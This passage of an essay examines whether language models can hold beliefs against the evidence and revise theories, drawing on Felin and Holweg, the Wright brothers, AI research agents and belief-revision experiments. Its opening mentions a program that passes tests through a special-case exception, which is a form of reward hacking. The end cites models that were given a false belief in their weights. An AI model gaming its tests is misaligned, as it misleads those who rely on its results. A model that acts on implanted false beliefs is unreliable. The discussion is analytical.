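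But tests cover only a few cases. If 1900 is the only century year tested, the program with a special exception for 1900 earns the same reward as the program with the real rule. The frog whose keeper rewarded it for catching pellets was in the same position. This training will satisfy someone who thinks learning from success and failure is enough to give a state a function, but it would not satisfy Davidson, because it involves no surprise in his sense.

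### Believing against the data

People sometimes hold a belief before they have good evidence for it, and then look for the evidence. Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that new knowledge often begins this way, and that language models cannot do it. They call the mismatch between belief and evidence a "data-belief asymmetry". In their view, a model learns from past text and repeats what is most common there.

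Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people could never fly, because no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896. In 1903 Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of large crowds, and *The New York Times* estimated that success might take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

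In a 1900 letter, Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, studied how birds turn, and built a wind tunnel to test different wings. Their measurements showed that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high.

Felin and Holweg imagine a language model from 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything written until then. They expect it to call Galileo deluded, because far more texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe than put the Sun there. The model would also have no way to tell Galileo's unpopular but correct view from actual delusions.

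Their account of training is too simple. A network can tell followers of Copernicus from followers of Ptolemy, just as it can tell careful texts from careless ones, and it might well continue a page of Galileo in his favour. But a network without a telescope could not look for the moons of Jupiter, and this part of the argument does not depend on how the network weighs texts.

The Wrights also probably did not need to believe in powered flight against the evidence. Someone who gave it one chance in twenty could still think a wind tunnel worth building, because people can take an idea seriously enough to test it even if they consider it unlikely. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a favourable example and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or merely ahead of its time. Unlike many stubborn people, the Wrights ran experiments that could have proved them wrong,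 and they corrected Lilienthal's numbers when their wind tunnel results contradicted them.

*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024), an early reply, points out that a prompt can make a model take an unpopular position. Asked whether a table is conscious, Claude 3 Sonnet said no. When prompted to act as a creative scientist developing theories to justify unexpected phenomena, it suggested that tables might have some rudimentary awareness. This is weak evidence of a contrarian belief, because the prompt assigned the model a role. The review's stronger argument is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, which a model might learn to produce the way it learned to produce sequences of words. The review concedes that a model that cannot act on its surroundings cannot discover anything new about them.

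Some systems can now design psychology experiments and run them on people recruited online. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) describes two, AUTOCOG and Auto-Psych. So far these have rediscovered, and in places improved, known explanations of familiar phenomena, such as why some series of coin tosses seem random.

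Mathematical discoveries are easier to check. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Anyone can confirm this by working through the algebra. The result is hard to reconcile with Felin and Holweg's claim that such systems only repackage existing knowledge, although they were writing about the AI of 2024 and allowed that later systems might do more.

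Li and colleagues also compared how people and models revise theories. They asked 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral students from various fields and 25 language models to predict which features of academic papers, such as the estimated share of female authors, are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality. The people and models each wrote a theory to explain their predictions, received the actual results, and then wrote a new explanation. The team turned each explanation into a vector and measured the distance between the first and the second, with 0 meaning no change.

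The models changed their explanations by an average of 0.145, compared with 0.102 for the people. But the people changed theirs more when their predictions had been worse. On a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (perfect), for each point lower their predictions scored, people changed their explanations by a further 0.105. For the models, the figure was 0.015, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

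This is close to the difference between revising a theory and merely changing it. It also complicates Felin and Holweg's picture, because the models readily altered their theories instead of staying stuck in the past. But the size of the changes had little to do with how wrong the models had been. The measure is crude, since rewording or lengthening an explanation can move its vector, and the models' explanations did get longer. The models also predicted at least as well as the average person on most of the tasks, so their theories did not always need more correction than people's.

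Models trained only on texts that predate a discovery may offer a better test of Felin and Holweg's claim. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short essays, Felin points to Ranke-4B, a family of models that researchers in Zurich trained on texts from before fixed dates, the earliest being 1913. Einstein published his explanation of Mercury's orbit in 1915. Researchers could give the 1913 model the real measurements of the orbit, then equally polished but invented ones, and compare its responses. If the model were connected to suitable tools, they could also check whether its output includes requests for the observations that would decide between Newton's theory and Einstein's.

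### The network and the system around it

Felipe Csaszar, who replies to Felin in the same collection, thinks it is a mistake to ask what a language model can do alone. He compares language models to transistors, which are useful as parts of larger circuits. One model might propose a plan, a second criticize it and a third simulate how competitors would respond, while other software runs experiments. He says such a system can improve only where it gets a clear signal of success, and that business strategy mostly lacks one. AlphaEvolve had a clear signal because separate software scored the programs its language models proposed.

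*LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes a system for scientific discovery in which a model is given the role of "Diogenes" and must contradict at least one well-supported hypothesis in every round. If an experiment vindicated Diogenes, the system would have found something by going against the data. But it would be odd to credit the network with the Wrights' conviction, because they chose to disagree with the consensus themselves, and the same network would have defended it under a different prompt.

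An agent may also need a separate component for revising its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that research agents which only planned and carried out experiments did not explicitly revise their beliefs. Its protocol has the agent assign each hypothesis a probability when proposing it and record how that probability changes. Hypotheses that survived testing and hypotheses that failed had largely overlapping starting probabilities, but their final probabilities were clearly separated. Testing therefore seems to have moved the probabilities in the right direction, though the paper does not rule out that the agent was lenient toward the hypotheses it had rated highly.

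In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked whether a record outside the head can be part of a thinker. They imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go. They argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he opens the notebook, because he relies on it as other people rely on memory. Someone who accepts this argument could say that a research system believes what its record contains, if it reliably consults the record and acts on it.

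Engineers could find out where a correction is stored by removing parts of the system one at a time. If they replaced a research agent's network but kept its record of refuted hypotheses, the new network could continue from there. If they erased the record instead, the original network would probably propose some of those hypotheses again. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues' models hold the belief that cakes bake best at 450 °F in their weights, so it would survive the loss of every note and tool.
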